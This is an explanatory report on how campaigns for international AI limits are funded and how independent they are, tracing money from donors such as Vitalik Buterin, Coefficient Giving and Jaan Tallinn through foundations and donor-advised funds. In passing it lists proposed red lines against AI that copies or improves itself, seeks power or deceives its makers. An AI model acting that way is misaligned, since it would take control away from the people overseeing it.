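# Who funds the campaigns for international limits on AI, and how independent they are

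## The campaigns, their money and the meaning of independence

Campaigns for international limits on artificial intelligence try to get governments to agree to prohibit certain AI systems, or certain uses of them, whatever benefit they might bring. Campaigners call such a limit a "red line". Some want a treaty listing red lines, while others want a single prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Small nonprofits run most of these campaigns, and many of the nonprofits depend on grants from a handful of foundations and wealthy individuals, several of whom made their fortunes in technology.

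Opponents treat the campaigns' dependence on donors as a reason to discount their demands. The campaigners answer that donors do not write those demands. To judge between them, a reader needs to know who the campaigns are, how money reaches them, and what "independent" could mean for an organisation that relies on donations.

### The campaigns

Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a United Nations meeting in New York on 22 September 2025. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris nonprofit; The Future Society, a nonprofit that advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), put the first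 signatories at more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with means of enforcing them, by the end of 2026. By July 2026 the campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, listed more than 300 individuals and 90 organisations, and named only CeSIA and The Future Society as its managers.

The organisers distinguish limits on how people use AI from limits on how AI systems behave. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an explainer on the AI policy site of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), gives an example of each. A ban on mass surveillance restricts the people who would deploy a system, even though the system may be capable of surveillance. A behavioural red line restricts the system's design. For example, the system must refuse to help with a biological weapon even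 when a user orders it to, and the developer must prove before release that it will refuse. According to the explainer, the developers of many current language models probably could not prove this. If enforced as described, such a red line could therefore keep products already on sale off the market, which is one reason people care who funds the campaigns.

The Global Call leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats, though its organisers offer examples, from AI control of nuclear launches to systems that copy themselves without permission. Its demand is therefore less specific than its name suggests, so there is less a donor could have dictated. Its signatories include employees of the companies that red lines would bind, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

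A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit founded in 2014, published the much blunter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its single sentence calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) put the first signatories at more than 700, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. By July 2026 the count stood at 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories do not all describe the statement in the same way. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, said it was neither a ban nor a moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His comment appears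 in the institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026.

Three other groups come up repeatedly. ControlAI lobbies legislators to prohibit superintelligence. On its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, it claims to have briefed more than 400 legislators in the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany. PauseAI is a volunteer-based protest movement that wants an international halt to training the most powerful AI systems until developers can show they are safe. Stop Killer Robots, the oldest of the three, is a coalition of civil society groups that wants a treaty on weapons able to choose and attack targets without human control.

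These organisations often sign one another's documents. PauseAI and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, both signed the Global Call, and in March 2026 the institute, ControlAI and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Adding up the names on open letters therefore counts some groups several times. But a shared signature is weak evidence of a shared funder. The declaration also carries the logos of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and unions get most of their money from members' dues.

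Governments have moved some way towards the campaigns' position. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which 22 leaders asked for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of a new international institution. The text is not binding and sets no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not join, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Three days later CeSIA, The Future Society and a third group, AI Safety Connect, welcomed the leaders' text. This time they also named a specific limit, urging governments in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026*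 (2026) to restrict recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself, until it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute signed the statement.

The weapons campaign fared worse. UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep talking until 2028 but no commitment to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The talks run by consensus, so any one country can block a result.

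### How the money travels

Grants differ in how much control they give the donor. A project grant pays for one piece of work, such as a poll or a workshop, and the recipient has to account for the money against that plan. With an unrestricted grant, the organisation decides what to spend the money on, though it still depends on getting another grant the next year. An endowment is capital that an organisation holds and spends over years. A nonprofit with $100 million in the bank and an annual budget of $5 million can go twenty years without a new gift, even if the capital earns nothing. Since much of a donor's influence comes from the prospect of another grant, an endowed campaign is more independent of its donors than one that relies on annual project grants. It is also more independent of everyone else, because it can survive without members or public support.

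Many donors give indirectly. In the United States, a donor can open a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity known as the sponsor. The donor hands over the money and takes the tax deduction immediately, then recommends grants later, with no legal deadline. The sponsor formally decides, but nearly always follows the recommendation. Other donors rely on an intermediary funder, such as Longview Philanthropy or the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose staff or advisers look for organisations worth supporting. Some intermediaries pool donors' money and make the grants themselves. Others issue grant recommendations, and no money moves until the donor acts. Adding an intermediary's recommendations to the donor's own list of grants therefore risks counting the same money twice.

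An early employee of a software company might put a dollar into a donor-advised fund as part of a much larger gift. The public can see almost nothing at this point. The fund's sponsor files an annual tax return, Form 990, with a single total for what it received from all its donors. It reports its largest donors to the tax authority by name, but it may black out those names in the public copy.

Some months later the owner asks the sponsor to send the dollar to an intermediary that pools money for work on AI risk. The sponsor has to publicly list every US organisation to which it gave more than $5,000 that year, so the intermediary's name and the amount are public. Which of the sponsor's many account holders asked for the grant remains private.

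The intermediary then grants the dollar to a campaign. If both are American charities, the grant appears in the intermediary's return in the same way. If the campaign is in Paris, the intermediary reports the region and the amount but not the recipient's name. Many intermediaries voluntarily publish their grants on their websites, sometimes with their reasons.

Finally, the dollar reaches the campaign. If the campaign is American, its own return gives its total income, its spending and the pay of its senior staff, but the public copy again omits the donors' names. A reader might find the dollar in three separate filings and still be unable to connect it to the person who gave it. A charity that uses the calendar year can also, with an extension, file as late as mid-November of the following year, so a gift made in January 2026 may first appear in November 2027.

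If the owner had given through a private foundation, the foundation's public tax return would have named the campaign and the sum. A cheque written directly to the campaign might have left no name on the public record. People choose these routes for tax reasons and convenience as well as for privacy, so an untraceable gift does not by itself show that anyone meant to hide it.

### Effective altruism

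Much of the dispute concerns donors associated with effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and arithmetic to work out where money or a career will do the most good. It took shape around 2010 in Oxford, where the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill were asking people to pledge a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Malaria bed nets were an early favourite. To compare causes, effective altruists ask how large a problem is, how many people already work on it, and whether more money would help.

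The same method led some of them to AI. Human extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so cutting its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, and far more if one also counts people who would otherwise have been born later. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Hardly anybody was working on the problem then, so by the movement's own tests a grant there looked like unusually good value. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy made it a priority in 2016. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supply most of the grantmaker's money. It has been called Coefficient Giving since late 2025.

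Critics dispute every step of that reasoning. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the probability of extinction, so a sceptic can fairly object that donors are multiplying a guess by a very large number. Many effective altruists still prefer to fund malaria nets. People who believe AI could end humanity also disagree about what to do: some campaign for a prohibition, while others have gone to work for AI companies in the hope of building the systems more carefully. Effective altruism has no membership list, so a critic who calls a campaign "EA-funded" may mean that Coefficient Giving pays its running costs, or only that one of its donors once took a giving pledge.

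### What a funding tie can show

People who argue about whether a campaign is independent are often arguing about different questions. One is who pays, which is on record, though the records are incomplete. Another is whether the money changes what the campaign says. Tax filings cannot show this, because a donor who seeks out groups that already want a ban looks the same in them as a donor who persuades a group to want one. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the group asked for before it got the money and whether it has ever opposed its funders. Donors can also have influence without changing anyone's mind. If they fund the groups that want a ban and leave the others short of money, the public will hear more about bans.

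Perceived independence is whether audiences believe that money has influenced a campaign's message. Researchers can study it with surveys and experiments, and it may differ from actual independence. An organisation that takes orders from nobody may lose trust because it has a famous donor, while one that does take orders may keep trust because its money came through a donor-advised fund and nobody knows who gave it.

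Who funds the campaigners doesn't directly affect whether they are right. ControlAI maintains that no method exists to control a superintelligent system. Whether that is true depends on the state of the engineering, not on the group's funding. Rejecting a claim because of its source is what logicians call the genetic fallacy.

A funding tie can, however, reduce how much the campaign's word should change a reader's confidence in a claim. Suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then hears it from an assessor who would make it 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The reader should now be 80% confident. A paid advocate might make the claim 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false. The odds are then 95 to 90, so confidence should rise only to about 51%. An advocate who would make the claim whether or not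 it were true gives the reader no information, and confidence should stay at 50%. The advocate's testimony would count as evidence against the claim only if there were reason to think that the funder pays specifically for falsehoods.

The same reasoning applies to endorsements, because ten organisations that share a funder may not have made ten separate judgements. The reasoning applies equally to claims by AI companies, which have a far more direct financial interest in the outcome.

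A tie is also a good reason to check a claim. The Future of Life Institute released a US poll alongside its Statement on Superintelligence. According to Hardin, 64% of respondents thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark summarized this as 95% of Americans not wanting a race to superintelligence. His 95% appears to be everyone outside the 5%, which would include any respondents with no opinion. Readers who know that a campaign published the poll have a reason to look for a gap like this between the summary and the results. The evidence for the gap is in the poll's own numbers, though, and the 64% still has to be judged on its merits.

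## Where the Future of Life Institute's money comes from and goes

Since 2021 the Future of Life Institute has relied almost entirely on one gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first large programme in 2015. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and a Reuters headline called the letter a "Musk-Backed Campaign". The conservative Capital Research Center cites that headline in InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*.

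### The first donors

Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial Intelligence Programs and Research*. The institute used his money to run what it describes as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. According to the tax returns collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, the institute recorded no more than $3.3 million in contributions in any year before 2021, so Musk must have paid in instalments or sent some of the money by another route. The institute took in about $13.5 million from 2014 to 2020 and reported no salaries. Today it refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's SpaceXAI.

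Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, made six grants to the Future of Life Institute, the last in 2020. They total $1,912,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* page. The largest, $1,186,000, was for reducing risks from AI. The other five were unrestricted and ranged from $100,000 to $250,000 each.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave the institute $500,000, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. The entry bases that figure on two rounds of grant recommendations in the fund's 2020 series. The institute recorded only $481,825 from all its donors in 2020, so some of the $500,000 must have reached it in another year.

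The two funders' combined $2.4 million equals a little under a fifth of what the institute took in up to 2020. There was a case for calling the institute "EA-funded" at that point, though not a very strong one. Within a year, a single gift had made those grants almost irrelevant to its budget.

### Buterin's tokens

Shiba Inu is a dog-themed cryptocurrency that an anonymous developer launched in 2020, more or less as a joke. The developer sent half of the tokens to Buterin for publicity, though he had not asked for them. The price then soared, and in May 2021 Buterin destroyed most of his tokens and gave much of the rest to charities, including the Future of Life Institute.

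InfluenceWatch puts the institute's share at $665.8 million, though nobody had offered that sum for it. American charities record a gift of property at its fair value on the day they receive it. For a token with a public price, that is the price of one token multiplied by the number of tokens.

A charity that sells a very large holding of tokens will usually get less than the holding's value at the latest trading price. Suppose it receives a million tokens when the latest trade was at $1, and records a gift of $1 million. Buyers will take 200,000 tokens at $1, another 300,000 at 90 cents, and the last 500,000 only at 70 cents. The charity receives $820,000 and must report a loss of $180,000, although it could never have sold the tokens for the full million.

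In its 2021 tax return, the Future of Life Institute reported $670.5 million in contributions, made up of Vitalik Buterin's gift of Shiba Inu tokens and about $5 million from others. It also reported a loss of $123.6 million on selling assets. Nearly all of that loss must have come from the tokens or from whatever the institute bought with them, because it owned only $2.4 million at the start of the year. Shiba Inu's price also dropped in the weeks after the gift, and the return doesn't show how much of the loss came from that drop and how much from the effect of the institute's own selling.

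Subtracting the loss from the gift leaves about $542 million. The institute lost a further $90.0 million on sales in 2022, and if some of those sales were also of tokens, the proceeds could be as low as about $450 million. Roughly $500 million is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the gift brought in, about fifty times what Musk gave.

Buterin attached no conditions, so his public break with the institute in 2026 did not cost it any of the money.

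### From the institute to Lightcone

The Future of Life Institute had $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. According to its *Statements of Financial Position*, it gave away $372.7 million during 2022 and lost $150.8 million on its investments, in a year when both shares and cryptocurrencies fell.

About half of the money the institute gave away went to two new charities that its own directors ran. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*, a profile in a commercial database of grantmakers, lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora wrongly dates both grants to 2025. Lightcone reported receiving its money in 2022, and Cause IQ, another database, dates the Future of Life Foundation's grant to the same year.

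According to its 2022 tax return, republished on the nonprofit filings site Siviq, Lightcone had no employees and four directors: Max Tegmark as president; Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as secretary; Tegmark's wife, Mihaela Chita-Tegmark, as treasurer; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. All four also sat on the institute's board. Lightcone counted only one of them as independent. At the end of the year it held $147.7 million, mostly in publicly traded securities, with smaller amounts in hedge funds and private companies.

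That leaves about $185 million of the 2022 grants, and Kindora lists recipients for only a few million dollars of it. The institute's full tax return should list any American recipients, but not foreign ones.

Donor-advised funds received much less, judging by the filings. The institute gave $10 million in 2021 to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds, according to Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute*. Lightcone gave the same sponsor $10 million in 2022, and explained in its return that it had opened a donor-advised fund there and "closely advises and monitors" how the sponsor distributes the money. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists two later grants to the sponsor, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million. If all four payments went into donor-advised funds, the total is $30.75 million, and the public cannot see which grants the directors then recommended.

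The structure also has a legal advantage. An American charity normally has to show that a good part of its income comes from the general public. Otherwise the tax authority treats it as a private foundation, which must pay a penalty tax on most lobbying. A charity funded by one man's gift would struggle to pass that test. Lightcone and the institute both avoid it as "supporting organisations", a category for charities that exist to help another charity. Both support the Future of Life Foundation, and the mission statement in Grantable's *Future of Life Institute* makes this explicit for the institute. The institute can therefore lobby governments without raising money from the public.

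### Living on the endowment

Lightcone now pays for nearly everything the institute does. The institute records these payments as contributions, which makes its accounts easy to misread.

The Future of Life Institute spent about $17 million in 2024, according to its *Finances* page for that year. Grants to other organisations made up 49% of this, staff 20%, contractors and professional fees 13%, media and outreach 11%, and events and office costs the rest. The institute raised $85,000 from individual and new donors, about 0.5% of its spending, and took the remainder from its endowment.

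Those numbers were unaudited, and one needs correcting. The Future of Life Institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 lists $17.4 million in spending, of which $7.3 million, or 42%, was grants to charities. The institute seems to have reached 49% by adding $1.2 million of "contracts and awards". The donations figure is correct. The institute recorded $21.1 million in contributions, but $21.05 million of that was investments, which leaves about $87,000. Kindora lists a grant from Lightcone for exactly $21,050,000, again under the wrong year.

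Contributions made up 99.4% of the institute's revenue on its tax return for 2024, but almost all of that money was Buterin's gift coming back through Lightcone. The high percentage is therefore not evidence that the institute depended heavily on donors' goodwill.

Subtracting Lightcone's payments from the institute's total contributions shows how little outsiders give. All amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

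| Year | Spending | Grants to other organisations | Received from Lightcone | Received from outside donors | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 16.1 | 13.4 | 0 | 670.5 | 537.1 |
| 2022 | 379.0 | 372.7 | 0 | 0.02 | 11.6 |
| 2023 | 16.3 | 9.2 | 4.25 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 17.4 | 7.3 | 21.05 | 0.09 | 5.1 |
| 2025 | 46.2 | 26.7 | 45.20 | 0.04 | 4.3 |

Even the $0.62 million in 2023 was mostly one person's money: InfluenceWatch reports that a single individual gave $600,000 of it.

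The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which the auditors signed in June 2026, show spending 2.7 times that of 2024. Lightcone supplied $45,197,838. Everyone else together gave about $37,000, less than a tenth of one per cent of what the institute spent. The institute told its auditors that it had done no fundraising. Its current *Finances* page still says that it continually seeks to diversify its funding. The page no longer gives a figure for outside income, though readers can work it out from the accounts.

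The institute has almost no need to please donors. If every outside donor had stopped giving in 2025, it would have lost less than a junior employee's salary. Its board controls the money, and since Lightcone's directors in 2022 all came from that board, the same people have decided both what the institute demands and whether to fund it. In 2025 the institute paid one of its directors $470,826 as an employee and another $333,185 in consulting fees. The board's control of the money protects the institute well against outside pressure, but it also means that no funder is likely to object if the board makes a mistake.

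The protection may not last long at the current rate of spending. Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, apparently at the end of 2024. Payments of $45 million a year would use that up in under four years, leaving aside investment returns and Lightcone's other grants. The institute would then have to cut back, draw on the Future of Life Foundation or another related body, or start raising money. The institute may also have access to some of the $185 million that Kindora's list does not account for.

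### The institute as a funder

More than half of the institute's spending in 2025 went on grants, so it funds others in the debate over limits as well as campaigning itself. Its grants have supported two of the three organisations that launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. It gave The Future Society $120,000 in 2021 for advocacy around the European Union's AI Act, and later $35,000 for work on AI governance. It also gave $365,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers, for its collaboration with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The third organiser, CeSIA, is not on Kindora's list, but as a Paris nonprofit it would not appear by name in an American tax return anyway.

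These grants are small and all predate the Global Call, so they are poor evidence that the institute paid for that campaign. They do show that the institute and the organisers already knew each other, which matters to anyone who treats the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence as separate judgements.

In 2024 the institute gave $1.5 million in general support to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, which Stuart Russell leads. Russell also founded the Berkeley centre and signed the Statement on Superintelligence. He was warning about the loss of control over AI years before this grant, so the money can't have given him the idea. But the grant is relevant to whether his signature counts as support from outside the institute's circle.

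The institute also sent $2.47 million through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation to a group of projects that included Encode, a youth-led group that lobbies for AI regulation; Tarbell, which funds journalists who cover AI; and The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. The filing gives only the total, so each group's share is unknown. The Elders and the institute also drafted an open letter asking governments to act on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and "ungoverned" AI. The institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $750,000 to study how AI affects global risk.

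The Improve the News Foundation, a media project that Tegmark founded, received more than any other outside organization on these lists except the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes money on to others. The institute gave Improve the News $8.3 million in three grants, and Lightcone gave it another $8.0 million. Some of the institute's other grants had nothing to do with AI, such as $1.1 million for a biodiversity conservation platform.

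The institute has also given money to funders linked to effective altruism. It gave $100,000 to Longview Philanthropy and $161,865 to Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to help pay for a fellowship programme for machine learning researchers. These sums are modest compared with the $1.9 million it received from Open Philanthropy, but they make it harder to describe the institute simply as a client of those donors.

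The audited accounts do not list the recipients of the $26.7 million in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page lists only some of them, because the institute awarded many grants through open calls for proposals. It includes "Unmasking AI", a project on the relationship between large technology companies and governments that aims to influence policy.

The institute has also begun to spend heavily on its own publicity. Marketing and communications cost it $0.96 million in 2023, $1.86 million in 2024 and $5.79 million in 2025, the year of the Statement on Superintelligence. The 2025 figure is more than its entire payroll. It includes other communications work, so the institute spent at most that much on advertisements under that heading. The accounts do not divide the total between campaigns. They end on 31 December 2025, two months before the Pro-Human AI Declaration, so the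 cost of the 2026 Pro-Human campaigns belongs in the next set, which would appear in mid-2027 if the institute keeps to the same timetable.

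## Who pays for the other campaigns

The Future of Life Institute can plan years ahead because its board controls a large reserve. The other campaigns rely mostly on grants that last a year or two, and much of what the public knows about their finances comes from appeals they wrote when they were short of money. An appeal is good evidence of what a group costs to run and what it hopes to do, but weaker evidence of what it has achieved, because the group wants readers to donate.

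### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

CeSIA, the French group that started the Global Call, was set up in May 2024 by EffiSciences, a French association that taught AI safety to students. EffiSciences then asked for money for it on Manifund, a website where charitable projects appeal to the public. The appeal included a budget of $338,000 for CeSIA's first twelve months: $212,000 for salaries, $74,000 for programmes, and $52,000 for offices, travel and other general costs. CeSIA had already raised $150,000 but did not say from whom. Its head of operations, Florent Berthet, had co-founded EA France, so CeSIA was connected with effective altruism through its staff from the start.

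CeSIA made its second appeal in December 2025, three months after the Global Call's launch. *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* asked for at least $150,000 and ideally $400,000. With nine days left before the Manifund page closed on 3 January 2026, nobody had pledged anything. Manifund returns all pledges if a project misses its minimum.

The $150,000 was to cover the first half of 2026 while CeSIA waited for larger funders, and the $400,000 a full year. The money would pay for:

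- the two people leading the work
- two or three trips to meet diplomats in New York and Geneva
- a workshop at an AI conference in Singapore
- an event at the AI summit in Delhi
- professional advice on lobbying at the UN

The appeal lists APCO, an international lobbying and public relations firm, under "Advisors/Partners". But it also lists the lobbying advice among the things donations would pay for, so it does not show that CeSIA had hired the firm.

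Manifund also asks each project how much it has raised in the past twelve months, and from where. CeSIA answered that Longview Philanthropy had recommended it on 9 December 2025 for $2 million over two years, and that it had not yet received any money. It listed no other funding, though the same page names five core staff, so either CeSIA was relying on older grants or its answer was incomplete.

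A million dollars a year would be about three times CeSIA's first-year budget and would probably make Longview's donors its main source of income. The recommendation came eleven weeks after the Global Call launched, so that money cannot have paid for the launch.

There is indirect evidence that CeSIA received further funding. *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, its recruitment notice from May 2026, advertised three jobs and set out a plan for the next 18 months. That would have been rash for a group that had only just covered its costs until June. CeSIA did not say in the notice who would pay the new staff, so the notice does not show whether Longview's recommendation became a grant.

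Longview Philanthropy's own publications are not much help. Its *Frontier AI Fund* page says that the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. That period ended before Longview recommended CeSIA, and Longview also advises donors who give outside the fund. It offers its detailed report to prospective donors of more than $100,000.

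The campaign was active in 2026. Its website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, describes six workshops in five countries within six months, two in Paris and one each in New York, London, Singapore and Delhi. CeSIA's appeal included the Singapore and Delhi workshops, which went ahead, so someone paid for them. The website also reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries.

According to the organisers, the same six areas of risk came up independently at every workshop, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and child safety. The evidence for this is weak, because the same campaign was behind all six workshops. All six areas are also among the examples of red lines on its website. Participants may have arrived with those examples in mind, or the organisers may have revised the list afterwards.

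CeSIA had hoped for a UN General Assembly resolution on red lines in September 2026. The leaders' call that Finland and Norway launched that month was a much looser text, and it came from 22 leaders rather than the Assembly.

The other half of the appeal concerned the AI companies, which each set their own threshold for when a model has become dangerous. These thresholds differ. For AI that speeds up AI research, CeSIA says OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's a twofold one. CeSIA wanted to bring the companies' safety teams together to agree on common thresholds, then persuade regulators to enforce them. It had held a pilot meeting in October 2024 with company staff and the heads of ten organisations. In the appeal, CeSIA said common thresholds would protect the more careful companies, whose rivals could otherwise undercut them. It asked the companies for their time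 and did not list any of them as a funder.

The May recruitment notice took a harder line, comparing AI in 2026 with banking before the 2008 crash, when credit rating agencies were paid by the firms whose products they graded. CeSIA therefore wants tests of AI models that do not depend on the companies' goodwill. The argument is fair, and it also applies to the funding of campaigns, including CeSIA's own.

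CeSIA spends some of its money on shaping public debate. It commissioned a survey from the polling firm OpinionWay and published it in 2026. *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* ("Only 8% of the French want to speed up AI") reports that 42% of respondents wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time. CeSIA wrote that faster development unites everyone against it, but about half of respondents were in neither group. The poll therefore shows that few people want to speed up AI, but not that a majority wants a pause.

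CeSIA is also trying to influence where other funders' money goes. In May 2026, as part of the digital work of France's G7 presidency, CeSIA and the Paris Peace Forum sent a questionnaire to governments, foundations and investors that support research on AI safety and cybersecurity. They wanted to find funding gaps and help funders coordinate. CeSIA depends on grants, and some of the foundations it was advising might one day consider its applications.

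The Global Call's other two organisers are The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The Future Society received the two small grants from the Future of Life Institute, $155,000 in all, long before the campaign began. The Berkeley centre has received much more from Open Philanthropy, whose grant announcements list about $5.6 million in 2016, to launch the centre, and about $11.4 million in 2021. Both Open Philanthropy grants were for five years of academic work. One of the three organisers therefore owed much of its growth to the best-known funder linked to effective altruism, though the grants do not show that Open Philanthropy paid for the Global Call.

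The Global Call has a more indirect connection with the Future of Life Institute. In 2024 the institute gave $1.5 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, whose interim head, Mark Nitzberg, is also the Berkeley centre's executive director and one of the Global Call's organisers. The campaign held one of its 2026 workshops at the association's conference in Paris, so the institute's money may have helped to pay for the venue, even if it never gave the campaign anything directly.

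### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The Global Call's organisers cite a statement from Beijing as one precedent for their claim that scientists already agree on red lines. Bengio, Hinton and other prominent researchers met there on 10 and 11 March 2024 for the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the meeting organisers' announcement, reports that the researchers called for a ban on AI that could copy or improve itself, seek power, deceive its makers, or help to build weapons of mass destruction. On the second day they presented the proposal to Chinese officials and company heads.

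The announcement names seven of the scientists and governance experts who took part. At least five of them later signed the Global Call, so the Beijing statement and the Global Call partly reflect the opinions of the same people.

The meeting's two hosts were the Safe AI Forum and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the Chinese government helped establish. The forum was then a project of FAR.AI, an American nonprofit that does research on AI safety. As the forum's fiscal sponsor, FAR.AI let it operate under FAR.AI's legal status as a charity and received donations on its behalf, so a grant to the forum in those years would show up as a grant to FAR.AI. The announcement does not list the meeting's funders. FAR.AI and the Beijing academy have both since signed the Global Call.

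The forum has two funders on record, one of which is the Packard Foundation, set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard. A page on the foundation's website, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 towards their core costs in 2026. Packard is an old general-purpose foundation better known for conservation and children's health, so its support is some evidence that interest in red lines extends beyond the effective altruist funders.

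The other is Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who was an early investor in Anthropic. His grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund include $580,000 for the forum's general support, paid via FAR.AI, and $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which recommended CeSIA. The Longview grant was for its own running costs, so it does not count towards the $2 million, but it means Tallinn helps pay the staff who choose which campaigns to recommend.

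The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a procedure in which several recommenders judge each application, so Tallinn doesn't simply pick the winners. A recommender draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good she thinks each further dollar would do.

Suppose a recommender has $300,000 to divide between two groups. She values the first dollar to group A at 10 points, falling steadily to zero at $500,000, and the first dollar to group B at 6 points, falling steadily to zero at $300,000. Group A gets the first $200,000, which brings the value of its next dollar down to 6 points, the same as B's first. The two groups then split the remaining $100,000 equally because their values fall at the same rate, so A ends up with $250,000 and B with $50,000.

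Tallinn draws similar curves for how far he wants to defer to each recommender, and software simulates many ways of dividing the money. He can then adjust the final amounts, so he delegates much of the judgement but keeps the final decision. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists his priorities, which include speed limits on AI, certificates for data centres, veto committees and off-switches. Applicants can therefore find out beforehand that he favours restrictions.

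### ControlAI

ControlAI is asking for more money than any other group in this section. *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Andrea Miotti (ControlAI's chief executive), Amadori and Alfour, puts the cost of a realistic attempt to win an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) at about $50 million a year, though the true figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. The appeal details what the money would buy, but it does not name anyone who has given so far or state the current budget.

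ControlAI's annual budget is probably a few million dollars. In a 2026 EA Forum assessment, a user called lgonza and a co-author put its staff in 2025 and early 2026 at 9 to 15 full-time employees. A team that size would typically cost one to three million dollars a year, plus whatever ControlAI spent on advertising. If that is right, ControlAI wants to grow at least tenfold.

ControlAI's legal form suits large, private donors. Its American arm is a 501(c)(4), a kind of nonprofit that may lobby without limit but cannot offer donors a tax deduction. Since 2020 such groups have not had to name their donors even to the tax authority. Its British arm is a nonprofit but not a registered charity. ControlAI invites gifts of $100,000 or more and says it is not set up to take smaller ones.

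The case for $50 million starts from Miotti and colleagues' argument that ministers rarely take bold positions alone, and act when pressure reaches them from many directions at once. On this account, most politicians have never heard anyone say plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. Telling them costs little and, in ControlAI's experience, often works. Because nobody wants to die, a campaign against extinction should meet far less organised opposition than one about an issue like abortion, on which American campaigners spent roughly $400 million in 2024.

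The $50 million would pay for about 18 people to brief members of Congress and six to approach state legislators. It would also pay for teams in every G7 country and at the European Union, on the scale of ControlAI's current team in Britain. About $16 million would go on advertisements, which would buy 1.8 billion YouTube views at around $9 per thousand. ControlAI expects to have two million email subscribers within a year, up from 180,000. About 2% of its subscribers write to their representatives when asked, so one email to two million people might produce 40,000 messages.

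Miotti and colleagues estimate a chance of about 10% that this would bring about a ban, and about 30% with $500 million a year. They describe these figures as mostly gut feeling and list six conditions that have to hold:

1. ControlAI keeps a healthy internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its estimates of costs, such as views per dollar, are roughly right.
3. Its methods work at the larger scale, and it can go on raising the money.
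4. Superintelligence becomes one of the ten most prominent political issues in the United States and two or three other large countries.
5. The governments that take up the cause understand it well enough to pursue an effective ban.
6. The major powers join, or the countries that do join are strong enough to deter the rest.

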